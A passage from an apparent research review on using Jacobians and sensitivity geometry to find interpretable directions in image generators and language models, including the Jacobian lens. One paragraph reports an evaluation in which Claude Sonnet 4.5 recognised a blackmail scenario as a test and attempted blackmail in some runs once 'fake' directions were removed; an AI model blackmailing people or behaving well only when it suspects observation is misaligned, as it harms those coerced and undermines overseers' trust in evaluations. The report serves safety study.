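| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 (1.03–1.82) | 1.79 (0.90–5.13) | 2.45 (1.38–4.84) |
| Best of five baselines in each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63) | 1.64 (0.75–4.35) | 1.49 (0.89–4.29) |

The results for GPT-2 Small cover four layers, and those for the larger models cover an early and a middle layer. The Euclidean ablation, whose medians were given earlier, is the most relevant comparison because it uses the same q. FishBack did better than this ablation in 80% of cases on GPT-2 Small, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. The geometry usually helps, but the ranges are wide, so the benefit varies a lot from case to case.

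The figure for Qwen includes only cases where both methods reached the target, so it warrants some caution. FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets on that model, depending on the layer, while the ablation reached 23% to 36%. At layers about three quarters of the way through both larger models, FishBack's advantage over the ablation was no longer statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues also tried H at earlier layers without carrying it back through the Jacobian. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen, this produced 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target divergence as G, depending on the layer. On Llama the difference was not significant. So a geometry that is right for the last activation can be a poor choice at earlier layers.

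We should expect FishBack to have some advantage because, for small steps, a direction chosen to minimise KL divergence can't do worse on total KL divergence than another direction with the same effect on the probe. The experiment also shows that a benefit remains after large changes and appears in the unrelated tokens.

The benefit depends on how q is spread across stiff and sloppy directions. In the two-neuron example, the 75-fold penalty for moving along q is the largest possible for that G. There would be no penalty if q lay along a single eigenvector. Picozzi used this relationship to predict the penalty before intervening on 11 models. Across 3,515 measurements, the actual penalty was typically about 97% of the prediction.

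These experiments are good evidence that the choice of geometry affects steering, but they don't test whether stiff directions are features. FishBack starts with known verb forms and finds a less disruptive way to change them, so it discovers no new concepts. A search for unknown features has no q to start from, and if it uses the eigenvectors of G instead, its results will depend on how we measure length in activation space.

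## Why did sensitive directions work in image generators?

The most successful uses of eigenvectors to find unknown features have been in image generators. Since 2018, researchers have used them to find directions that turn a head, change hair colour or make a face look older, without labels and mostly without a dataset.

Much of this work used generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN's generator turns a latent code z, a list of perhaps 128 or 512 random numbers, into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the second network misclassifies as real. Nobody specifies what each number in z should control, and changing one number usually has an unpredictable effect on the image.

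### Stiff directions in GANs

*A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (Ramesh, Choi and LeCun, 2018) computes the Jacobian of the whole generator, from the code to the pixels, at a single random code. The Jacobian's leading right singular vectors are the stiffest directions in the code, the ones along which a small step changes the pixels most.

In one GAN trained on celebrity photographs, the first two directions changed hair length and which way the face pointed. The third shortened the fringe, the fourth and fifth changed the background colour, and the sixth and seventh changed the hair colour. Ramesh and colleagues judged these effects by eye, comparing them with the effects of equal-sized steps in random directions.

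For larger edits, they took a small step, recomputed the Jacobian and continued along the new singular vector. In a GAN trained on pictures of bedrooms, following the leading singular vector this way smoothly changed the camera angle without changing the contents of the room.

Pixel distance is a crude measure of how different two images look. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) replace it with LPIPS, a distance that approximates human judgements of similarity by comparing activations in an image-recognition network. Their sensitivity matrix is the Hessian of the squared LPIPS distance between the original image and the changed one. They compare this matrix to Fisher information, with image distance in the role of KL divergence.

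They computed this matrix at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each of several GANs and found eigenvalues spanning 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, moving along the top eigenvectors changed an animal's head direction, size and apparent distance from the camera. Moving along lower ones changed the background, the shading or details that were hard to see.

### Using the weights alone

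SeFa, the method in Shen and Zhou (2020), *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, finds sensitive directions without needing a latent code. The first step of a typical generator computes Az + b, where z is the latent code and A is a matrix of weights. Moving z a distance α along a direction n changes the result by αAn, whatever z is. The directions that change it most are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA, which take less than a second to compute.

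StyleGAN feeds its code into every layer, so Shen and Zhou could choose which layers' weights to include in A. In a model that generates images of cars, directions from the early layers rotated the car, those from the middle layers changed its shape, and those from the late layers changed its colour.

It is surprising that this works, because the calculation ignores everything the network does after A. Wang and Ponce offer a partial explanation. In a trained BigGAN, later layers strongly amplify the same directions that the first few layers amplify most. When they shuffled the weights, this agreement disappeared and the overall spectrum became flatter.

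A related method instead measures changes in an intermediate code. StyleGAN2 turns z into this code, w, and then draws the image from w. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) decomposed the Jacobian from z to w and kept its left singular vectors, which are the directions in which w moves furthest when z changes. They proved that, if the generator is treated as linear near z, these directions are the principal components of the w codes produced by small random changes to z.

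Their directions changed the length of a car and the age of a cat, and they preserved image quality over longer steps than SeFa's did. But these directions show how much w varies, and the image may not be especially sensitive to a direction in which w varies a lot, so this success is weaker evidence for stiff directions than it first appears.

### Editing an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The noise level t starts at T and falls to zero. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that differentiating through the whole process takes a lot of computation, since it can take 100 steps. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) differentiates only part of one step. It uses the Jacobian of the bottleneck,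 a layer in the middle of the denoising network, with respect to the noisy image.

They edit a photograph as follows:

1. Run the process in reverse to find the noise that would regenerate the photograph. (To edit a newly generated image, start from random noise instead.)
2. Remove noise until an intermediate level, such as 0.6T, to get a partly noisy image x.
3. Find the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian at x by power iteration. Three vectors take about 10 seconds on one graphics card, and 50 take three to four minutes.
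4. Choose a vector v and add γ[ε(x + v) − ε(x)] to x. Here ε(x) is the noise that the network predicts in x, and γ sets the strength of the edit. Adding v directly has a similar effect but can leave the image noisy.
5. Remove the remaining noise to get the edited image.

Edits at level T changed broad attributes such as age or species, while edits at 0.6T changed details such as nose colour or facial expression. The researchers named these attributes after looking at the results. With a text-to-image model, they could include a prompt when they computed the Jacobian. When the prompt was "lion", all the leading directions made an animal more like a lion.

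Random directions badly distorted the image. But when Park and colleagues projected a random direction onto the space spanned by the leading singular vectors, it produced a sensible edit, such as a change of pose. This suggests that the space as a whole is meaningful, but not that the individual singular vectors are special, since an arbitrary mixture of them also worked.

Other researchers have found similar edits. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) used singular vectors of a denoiser's Jacobian to change gender, hairstyle and colour. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) started from the bottleneck and found directions that moved the eyes or mouth.

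### Are stiff directions easier to describe?

Wang and Ponce ran the most informative test of interpretability, with 185 online participants and four GANs. Each participant saw five images change along the same direction and rated how similar the five changes were and how hard they were to describe. Each direction was one of the top ten eigenvectors, one of the bottom ten, or a random direction at right angles to the top 15.

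| | Top eigenvectors | Random directions | Bottom eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Similarity of the five changes (9 = most similar) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change (9 = hardest) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The steps along the top eigenvectors were 5 to 10 times shorter than the others, so these directions were clearly more sensitive. Their effects were also slightly more consistent from image to image. But participants found them no easier to describe than the random directions, and the small difference in scores could easily be chance. This suggests that a direction in an image generator may be easy to describe even if it isn't an eigenvector, as long as the step is large enough to visibly change the image.

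The other evaluations are weaker. Shen and Zhou asked ten people to count how many of the top 50 SeFa directions obviously changed an image and how many were meaningful. For the earliest layers of five models, both counts were between 9 and 15. They didn't include random directions for comparison, so it is hard to know how impressive these counts are.

Choi and colleagues say they found many of their examples by manual inspection, and they applied the edits only to selected layers. Hand-picked examples can show that meaningful directions exist, but not how common they are.

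The longest list in Ramesh and colleagues has 19 directions with descriptions, three of which are the same, "hair color and hair style". The list comes from a GAN that they had trained to align its 32 leading singular vectors with individual entries of z. It is therefore good evidence that training can encourage separate controls, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary GAN contains.

### Mixed attributes and changing directions

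Many of the directions changed several attributes at once. When Park and colleagues added a beard to a woman's face, the face also became male. They attribute this to the training data, in which women rarely have beards.

Shen and Zhou had a similar problem with glasses. In one face model, their best direction for glasses raised an attribute classifier's glasses score by only 0.09, but raised its gender score by 0.55 and its age score by 0.46. A method trained on labelled examples raised the glasses score by 0.24. They explain that glasses don't change the image enough to produce a leading eigenvector. A search for stiff directions can therefore miss an interpretable attribute, even one that anyone can recognise.

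The meaning of a direction can also depend on the starting point. Ramesh and colleagues followed the leading singular vector from four different faces. It changed the angle of the first face, the gender of the second, the hair length of the third and the hair colour of the fourth.

The meaning of a singular vector can even change along a single path. In one experiment, a small GAN with three latent dimensions learned to draw shapes that differed in type, size, rotation and position. Following the first singular vector shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and then began to rotate it.

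Wang and Ponce seem to report the opposite, that sensitivity is very similar throughout latent space. They took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how sensitive the image was to them at another code, and compared those sensitivities with the second code's own eigenvalues. On a log scale, the average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN and between 0.64 and 0.73 for the z codes of two StyleGAN models.

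These findings are compatible. The eigenvalues span six orders of magnitude, so the correlation can be high if very stiff and very sloppy directions stay that way, even if the individual stiff directions mix or change places. The broad split between stiff and sloppy directions is still useful. *Controllable GAN Synthesis Using Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion* (2022) discarded the bottom eigenvectors to speed up training and reported no loss of editing quality.

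In diffusion models, Park and colleagues found that the leading directions of different images were most alike at the highest noise level, T, and diverged as the noise decreased. A direction found in one image could edit other images well at T, but less well at 0.6T.

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) add a step to separate the attributes. They generate 10,000 images for a concept and compute 10,000 gradients, each showing how to change the concept's text embedding to make one image more like another. They describe the raw gradients as entangled and noisy, and separate them into directions with principal component analysis or, for more interpretable directions, a sparse autoencoder. This method still uses the model's derivatives, but it also needs a dataset, though the model generates it.

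### Why the directions had visible meanings

Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, give a formula that helps to explain the results in diffusion models. Suppose that a noisy image is x = t x₀ + (1 − t)ε, where x₀ is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and t is now the share of the clean image. For a perfect denoiser, the Jacobian from the noisy image to the predicted clean one is

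J = t/(1 − t)² × Cov(x₀ | x)

The last term is the covariance of all the clean images that could have produced x. For example, suppose x could equally well have come from either of two portraits that differ only in which way the head is turned. The covariance then has only one direction with an eigenvalue above zero, which is the difference between the portraits, so the denoiser's only stiff direction turns the head.

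Real denoisers only approximate this, and Park and colleagues used the Jacobian to the bottleneck rather than to the clean image. Still, the formula may explain why stiff directions often match visible attributes, since pose, age and hair colour are some of the main ways plausible faces differ. Wang and Ponce similarly suggest that their method for GANs may amount to a nonlinear principal component analysis of the images. GANs with different designs, trained on similar sets of faces, had top eigenvectors for the same attributes: head direction, gender and age.

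Stiff directions may therefore reveal the largest variations in the training data, which is useful for editing images but doesn't show that the network computes with each variation separately.

The sensitivity matrix at a language model's last activation is also a covariance, taken over the unembedding rows of the possible next tokens. But it describes uncertainty about one token, while the denoiser's matrix describes uncertainty about a whole image. An attribute such as a person's age can affect much of a picture at once, whereas a comparable attribute of a text may have little effect on the next token.

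### Do the same conditions hold in language models?

One advantage of GANs is that the distribution of z is known. Its entries are usually independent Gaussians with the same variance, so a step of a given length covers the same number of standard deviations in every direction. The Euclidean and covariance rulers therefore agree up to a constant factor. *GANSpace* (2020) points out that the distribution of z favors no direction, so if the image changes much more along some directions than others, the generator must be the cause.

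A language model's residual stream has no such known distribution, and the two measures of distance can disagree. Such a distribution can't be essential, though, because SeFa also found meaningful directions for StyleGAN's intermediate code w, which isn't Gaussian. Language models also have an advantage, because KL divergence is a natural measure of change in their output, while researchers working on images had to choose between pixels, LPIPS and a hidden layer.

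The latent space of a GAN is also smaller than the residual stream of a language model. It has 128 dimensions in the celebrity GAN and 512 in StyleGAN2, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. The method can still work in much larger spaces, since some of the diffusion models that Park and colleagues edited work on images of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 numbers.

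A more important difference is that a GAN's latent code determines the whole image, while the activation at one token is only part of what a language model uses to continue a text. The goals also differ. Someone editing faces may need only ten good controls, but ten meaningful directions in a language model would reveal little about the thousands of other features it may have, especially if they are in superposition.

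The last condition is that a person can see what a step does. Moving a GAN's code changes the image smoothly, and a row of five pictures is often enough to recognise the change. In a language model, a small step changes the probabilities of the next token but may leave the generated text the same. A researcher can list the tokens that become more likely, or take a larger step and read what the model writes. Both methods are slower and easier to misread than a row of pictures, because the researcher may have to try the same direction on many prompts before a pattern is clear.

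## Are the leading singular vectors of language models features?

The few direct tests suggest that the leading singular vectors of language models are mostly not features, or at least not ones that people can recognise. The most careful test found nothing interpretable in two small models, and informal trials found either nothing or broad mixtures of writing styles. The most successful method based on the same derivatives uses directions from the model's vocabulary instead of singular vectors.

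### The local interaction basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to rewrite a network's activations so that each new coordinate would be a feature. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on a dataset and find the principal components of each layer's activations. Drop the directions in which activations hardly vary, and rescale the others so that each has a variance of 1.
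2. For every data point, compute the Jacobian from this layer to the next, and stack all of these Jacobians into one tall matrix.
3. Rotate the activations to line up with the right singular vectors of the tall matrix. Drop the directions with singular values near zero, and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

The method works backwards from the last layer, so each Jacobian measures the effect on features already chosen in the next layer.

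The right singular vectors of the tall matrix are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ summed over the data points, so the method finds directions that are stiff on average. It measures length in standard deviations and effects at the next layer.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the next layer depends only on h₁ + 0.1h₂. Principal component analysis alone would rank the second neuron first because it varies more. After rescaling, the next layer depends on the sum of the two coordinates, so the Jacobian is (1, 1) at every data point. Its only singular vector with a nonzero singular value points along that sum, so the method keeps only that direction.

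The method grew out of a theory about why networks are hard to interpret. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that many different weights can produce the same function. They describe three sources of this freedom, which they call degeneracy:

- **Dependent activations.** If one neuron's activation is always twice another's, the next layer can raise its weight on the larger one by 1 and lower its weight on the smaller one by 2 without any effect.
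- **Dependent gradients.** If later layers ignore some direction, the weights that write to it can take any value.
- **Matching ReLUs.** If two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, they act together as a linear layer. Their outgoing weights can then compensate for changes that mix their incoming weights.

They propose that a description without this freedom would be easier to interpret, and they give some evidence that its parts would interact more sparsely. The local interaction basis removes only the first two kinds of degeneracy.

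Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared their basis with principal components in two toy models: a small transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In both, their features were more relevant to the network's computation than the principal components were. In the classifier, their features also interacted more sparsely, meaning the researchers could delete more of the connections between layers without losing accuracy.

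In the addition model, groups of strongly interacting features matched the separate frequencies of the periodic (Fourier) functions that the network uses to add. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the team worked, calls its picture of these groups a "cherry picked result". Even in this model, the individual features were only about as interpretable as principal components.

The method failed on both language models the team tried, Tinystories-1M (a tiny model trained on simple stories) and GPT-2 Small. The features interacted slightly more sparsely than principal components in Tinystories-1M, but no more sparsely in GPT-2 Small. The team could not identify any interpretable features or groups in either model. Measuring effects on the final layer instead of the next one gave similar results.

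The most likely explanation is superposition, where a model has more features than dimensions. The team had deliberately assumed that this was not the case. In the comments on Apollo Research's summary, one reader suggested another cause, which is that the gradients could miss an important connection when attention puts nearly all its weight on one token, because small changes then barely affect the attention. Someone replied that this was unlikely, because gradients taken along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, and attributed the failure to superposition.

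This is fairly strong evidence that one particular orthogonal basis is not meaningful as a whole in small language models. It is weaker evidence about large models, and about whether a few of the leading directions might be meaningful.

### Singular vectors on a single prompt

The local interaction basis combines Jacobians from a whole dataset, which might blur directions that are clear on a single input. In 2024, Andrew Mack reported an informal trial on one prompt. He had been using gradient descent to train steering vectors that changed a later layer's activations as much as possible, and someone asked whether the first singular vector of the Jacobian would work as well.

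The question makes sense because, for small vectors, the leading right singular vectors already maximise this change, so no training is necessary. Mack had already tried the first few of these directions in Qwen-1.8B, on a prompt about making a bomb. They did nothing interesting at any size he tried, and he concluded that full gradient descent was probably necessary. (He later developed deep causal transcoding, which also uses information beyond the first derivative.)

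The evidence is very limited. Mack tried a few directions in one small model on one prompt and reported the result in an online comment without any measurements.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, got a more encouraging result with a slightly different matrix, a "detached" Jacobian that treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants. For example, the Swish function multiplies x by sigmoid(x), which is 0.73 when x is 1. Holding the sigmoid constant gives a slope of 0.73, and multiplying this slope by x gives the exact output. The true slope is 0.93, because the sigmoid also rises with x.

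Multiplying the detached Jacobian by the input therefore reproduces a model's output with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. But the detached Jacobian doesn't measure sensitivity, which depends on the true slope.

Golden decomposed this matrix for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The leading singular vectors on the output side matched tokens such as "most" and "one", and in some other models they matched words related to bridges and the Golden Gate. The leading vectors on the input side matched words from the prompt and some tokens with no clear connection to it.

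The output words are less surprising than they seem, because the matrix has to reproduce the model's prediction and only a few of its singular values are large. Its leading output directions will therefore probably combine to point towards the predicted token. To find features, we have to look at the input directions, from which Golden mostly recovered the words of the prompt. He also decomposed individual layers and reports that semantic concepts emerge as the layers build up the prediction.

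### One direction for every token

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method that uses the Jacobian differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They build it in three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian from a token's activation at the chosen layer to the final activations of that token and every later one.
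2. Average these Jacobians over all positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which gives a single matrix J for the layer.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, multiply its unembedding row w by Jᵀ. The result is the direction at this layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J, apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

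*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a slightly fuller formula, JᵀΓᵀw, where Γ contains the final normalisation's learned scale factors. These factors can matter a lot because they determine how strongly each entry of the final activation affects the logits.

None of these steps requires an eigendecomposition. Consider a layer with two dimensions, where J stretches the first axis by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The singular vectors are the two axes, and the J-lens directions for three made-up tokens are:

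| Token | Unembedding row | J-lens direction |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.8, 0.8) |
| dog | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.8, 0.8) |
| rain | (0.8, −0.6) | (2.4, −0.6) |

There are more J-lens directions than dimensions, and none of them is a singular vector. But the Jacobian does pull them towards the stiff axis. The row for "cat" is 53 degrees from that axis, while its J-lens direction is 24 degrees away.

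Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give the general relation:

Jᵀw = Σ σᵢ (uᵢ · w) vᵢ

Here vᵢ and uᵢ are the input and output singular vectors of J, and σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. So every token direction is a mixture of singular vectors, in proportions determined by the token's unembedding row. The Jacobian determines how much each vector can contribute.

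Because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, many different mixtures of J-lens directions can add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues allow only mixtures with positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. They use the term "J-space" for the set of activations these mixtures can produce. The J-space can accommodate superposition because the J-lens directions don't have to be orthogonal.

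Each derivative describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the activation, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the average derivative to the best linear prediction of the output from the activation. It uses Stein's lemma, which implies that a function's average slope equals the slope of its best-fitting line if its input has a Gaussian distribution.

For f(x) = x³ and a standard Gaussian x, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If x is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Ostrow and colleagues doubt that the Gaussian version of this argument explains the J-lens, because a few entries in a transformer's activations can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* does analyse how departures from a Gaussian distribution affect the result.

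### Do the token directions affect reasoning?

The best evidence for the J-lens comes from changing activations. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" at middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

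Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept for another changed the model's top answer to the one that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the effect doesn't come entirely from the "ant" direction already containing some of the direction for "6", because then both swaps should work at the same layers.

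A further experiment tested how much of a concept's effect depends on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found a contrastive direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They split this direction into a mixture of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder, then exchanged each part separately on 90 questions:

| Part exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
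| J-space part of the contrastive directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the contrastive direction's variance, but it produced most of the effect. A method that ranks directions by how much of an activation they explain could easily miss it. This is one of the strongest results for using derivatives to look for features.

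The directions also appear to be stiff, at least in their effect on the next layer. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). In middle layers, the MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones. They warn that this is only a rough measure, because an MLP may respond differently when the rest of the activation is present.

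The interventions don't always work. In another test, they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across several kinds of question. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. Swapping countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swapping numbers worked in none at the normal strength. The failures were concentrated among concepts that the lens had detected only weakly.

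Some computations also bypass the J-space. When the researchers swapped the directions for Spanish and French, Sonnet 4.5 identified a Spanish passage as French. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the same swap. The "Spanish" direction therefore affects what the model says about the language, but the model doesn't need it to write in Spanish.

The lens can reveal behaviour that isn't visible in the model's answers. In a test where an AI assistant has a chance to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that the situation was artificial. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, and in 13 when Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model still refused in most runs, so its suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

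### Limits and replications

The most obvious limitation of the J-lens is that it only has directions for single tokens. It has a direction for "black" but none for "blackmail" if the model splits that word into several tokens, and it worked much less well on concepts that took several tokens to write. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative from the average activations that precede each of about 12,700 common words, which handled long and short words about equally well. This alternative again requires a dataset, with a few hundred passages for every word.

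The lens also lists concepts without showing how they are related. Some of its lists make no sense to a human reader, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Even in the best layers, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in activations, so it can't contain everything the model represents.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, reports that the paper's core claims held up in Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. The reviewer was convinced that models store intermediate results along consistent directions, but considers the J-lens a rough way to find them and expects many false positives. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, which makes those cases harder to interpret as evidence of separate reasoning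 steps.

The review also suggests that much of the J-lens's advantage over the older logit lens comes from including effects on later tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, which is the same as replacing J with the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens was better at revealing known intermediate concepts on all six of their sets of prompts, and that averaging over only ten prompts was enough to beat the logit lens. But most of this advantage disappeared when they restricted the J-lens to effects on the current token.

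An independent attempt to use the J-lens on GPT-2 failed. On 60 held-out prompts, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at identifying the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places further ahead. Fitting it to 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

The next-token result is consistent with Anthropic's findings, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens. They wanted it to show intermediate concepts, which often differ from the next word. The poor predictions of later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the lens is designed to include effects on those tokens. The GPT-2 experiment didn't test intermediate concepts or interventions. Both models are also far smaller than the ones where the lens worked, and it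 is unclear how much model size matters.

### The singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian

Ostrow and colleagues show that, for the averaged Jacobian J and a direction v, the length of Jv is the product of three numbers: the average size of v's effect, how consistent that effect is across later tokens, and how consistent it is across contexts. The leading singular vector is the direction with the largest product.

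Opposite effects cancel, as in the earlier example with two prompts. A direction that moves the output by +10 in one context and −8 in another has an average effect size of 9 but a consistency of 1/9, so the product of the two is 1. A direction that moves the output by +3 in both contexts has a product of 3, so it ranks higher.

Ostrow and colleagues measured these quantities on new text in four open models. The leading J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions, and the values declined steadily with rank. Principal components also had surprisingly large effects. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the J-lens after the fifth direction. These results confirm that averaging selects for consistent effects, but a direction could have a consistent effect without corresponding to a nameable concept.

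The closest thing to a test of whether people can interpret such directions is an informal post, *an exploration of the j lens*, about the 31-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 4. The post first looked for leading directions by measuring Euclidean distance at the final layer, before applying the learned scale factors. A few directions seemed to account for nearly all the sensitivity, but steering along them did very little. The scale factors shrink some entries about 30 times as much as others, so a large change in the final activation could have almost no effect on the logits. A poorly chosen distance measure can therefore make directions look stiff even when they barely affect the model's output.

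Measuring change in the logits caused a different problem, because the top directions in early layers slightly raised the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which never appeared in the sampled text. The author finally calculated the standard deviation of the logit changes for each prediction, weighting tokens by the model's predicted probabilities, and ranked directions by the average. For one prediction, this standard deviation is the square root of the quantity that G measures. Because the square roots are averaged, the leading directions are no longer eigenvectors of a single matrix, but an optimiser found nearly the same directions from three different starting points.

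The post describes the two leading directions at layer 30. Steering one way along the top direction produced British spellings, emotional language and old-fashioned characters, while steering the other way produced corporate prose. In a description of a fictional village, steering one way added a manor and a lord, and steering the other way added new businesses. The post suggests that this direction might represent what kind of document the text comes from.

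The next direction ran from academic or legal language to a mixture of party talk and childlike simplicity. Under strong steering towards the childlike end, the model wrote a tenancy agreement that banned pets "no matter how cute they are".

These directions clearly affect the text in recognisable ways, so at least some leading directions have meaning. But each seems to combine several things that a reader would normally separate, such as Britishness and emotion. The post can't establish whether they are mixtures of features or broad categories that the model really uses. The post describes its analysis as about 30% finished and doesn't report how random directions compare. That control matters because participants in Wang and Ponce's study of image generators found random directions about as easy to describe as the leading ones.

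### The missing comparison

So far, the Jacobian has given readable directions when researchers combined it with the vocabulary, and mostly unreadable or mixed ones when they used its own orthogonal basis. It is tempting to conclude that singular vectors are the wrong units, but the experiments used different models, layers and standards of success. (Noroozi and colleagues avoided the question by using the leading directions only as a filter before training an SAE.)

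None of these studies compares the leading singular vectors with the token directions of the same averaged Jacobian on the same tests. A good start would be to repeat Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with contrastive directions, but split each concept's direction using 25 singular vectors instead of 25 J-lens directions. A researcher could then exchange the two parts and see how often the answer changes.

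The comparison would have to account for the lens having more directions to choose from. Selecting 25 from a whole vocabulary is likely to give a closer fit than selecting 25 from a few thousand singular vectors, even if the tokens are irrelevant. A suitable control would be to apply the same random rotation to every unembedding row before multiplying by Jᵀ. This would keep the number of directions and the angles between the rows but break their connection to words. If the rotated directions worked as well as the real ones, the lens's advantage would come from its larger choice of directions. If they failed, that would be good evidence that the vocabulary supplies information about the model's features that the model's sensitivity alone does not.

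## Can an eigendecomposition find more features than dimensions?

A single eigendecomposition can't find more features than dimensions, because the sensitivity matrix of a layer with d dimensions has at most d orthogonal eigenvectors. A model in superposition has more than d features, so one eigendecomposition can't give each feature its own eigenvector. But researchers can also compute a different matrix for every input, or compute higher derivatives. In theory, either approach can identify far more than d features, although the proofs apply to much simpler networks than language models.

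### What a quadratic response can single out

To correct the interference between overlapping features, a model would have to respond more strongly to every feature than to directions that aren't features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that a model can't do this if its response is quadratic.

Suppose the features have unit directions f₁, f₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and that a step v has the effect

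Σ wᵢ (fᵢ · v)² = vᵀAv, with A = Σ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ

A has at most d positive eigenvalues, however many features go into this sum, so it can't place many thousands of separate directions above all the others.

The problem remains even without superposition, when the features are orthogonal and there are no more of them than dimensions. If all the weights are equal, every direction has the same effect, so the effect doesn't distinguish features from other directions. If the weights are 9, 4 and 1, an equal mixture of the two strongest features has an effect of 6.5, which is more than the second or third feature has alone. The effect of a step of length one is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so when the weights are unequal, some mixture of strong features always has a larger effect than the weakest feature.

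This shows that high sensitivity can't serve as a test for features, but eigenvectors could still be features, because a mixture of features can be sensitive without being an eigenvector. With weights of 9, 4 and 1, the three eigenvectors are exactly the three features. An eigendecomposition therefore finds the features if they are orthogonal and their weights all differ.

An eigendecomposition cannot recover overlapping features, even when there are few of them. Two neighbouring features in Levine's pentagon, with equal weights, gave eigenvalues of 1.31 and 0.69. Two orthogonal features with weights of 1.31 and 0.69 can produce the same matrix, so it is impossible to tell from the matrix alone which pair the model uses.

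In a large space with many features, the stiffest directions can be quite far from all of them. For example, if 65,536 features of equal weight point in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, then by random-matrix theory the eigenvalues of A run from about 9 to 25. A step along any one feature has an effect of about 17, of which 1 comes from the feature itself and 16 from its small overlaps with all the others. The features are therefore near the middle of the range, and a step along one of the stiffest eigenvectors has an effect almost 50% larger than a step along any feature.

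### Three features in a plane

Features can also be completely invisible to a quadratic response. Take three lines in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with equal weights. A step along one of them has projections of 1, ½ and ½ onto the three lines, ignoring signs. A step midway between two of them has projections of 0.866, 0.866 and 0. The table adds up powers of these projections:

| | On a feature | Midway between two features |
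|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth powers | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Sixth powers | 33/32 | 27/32 |

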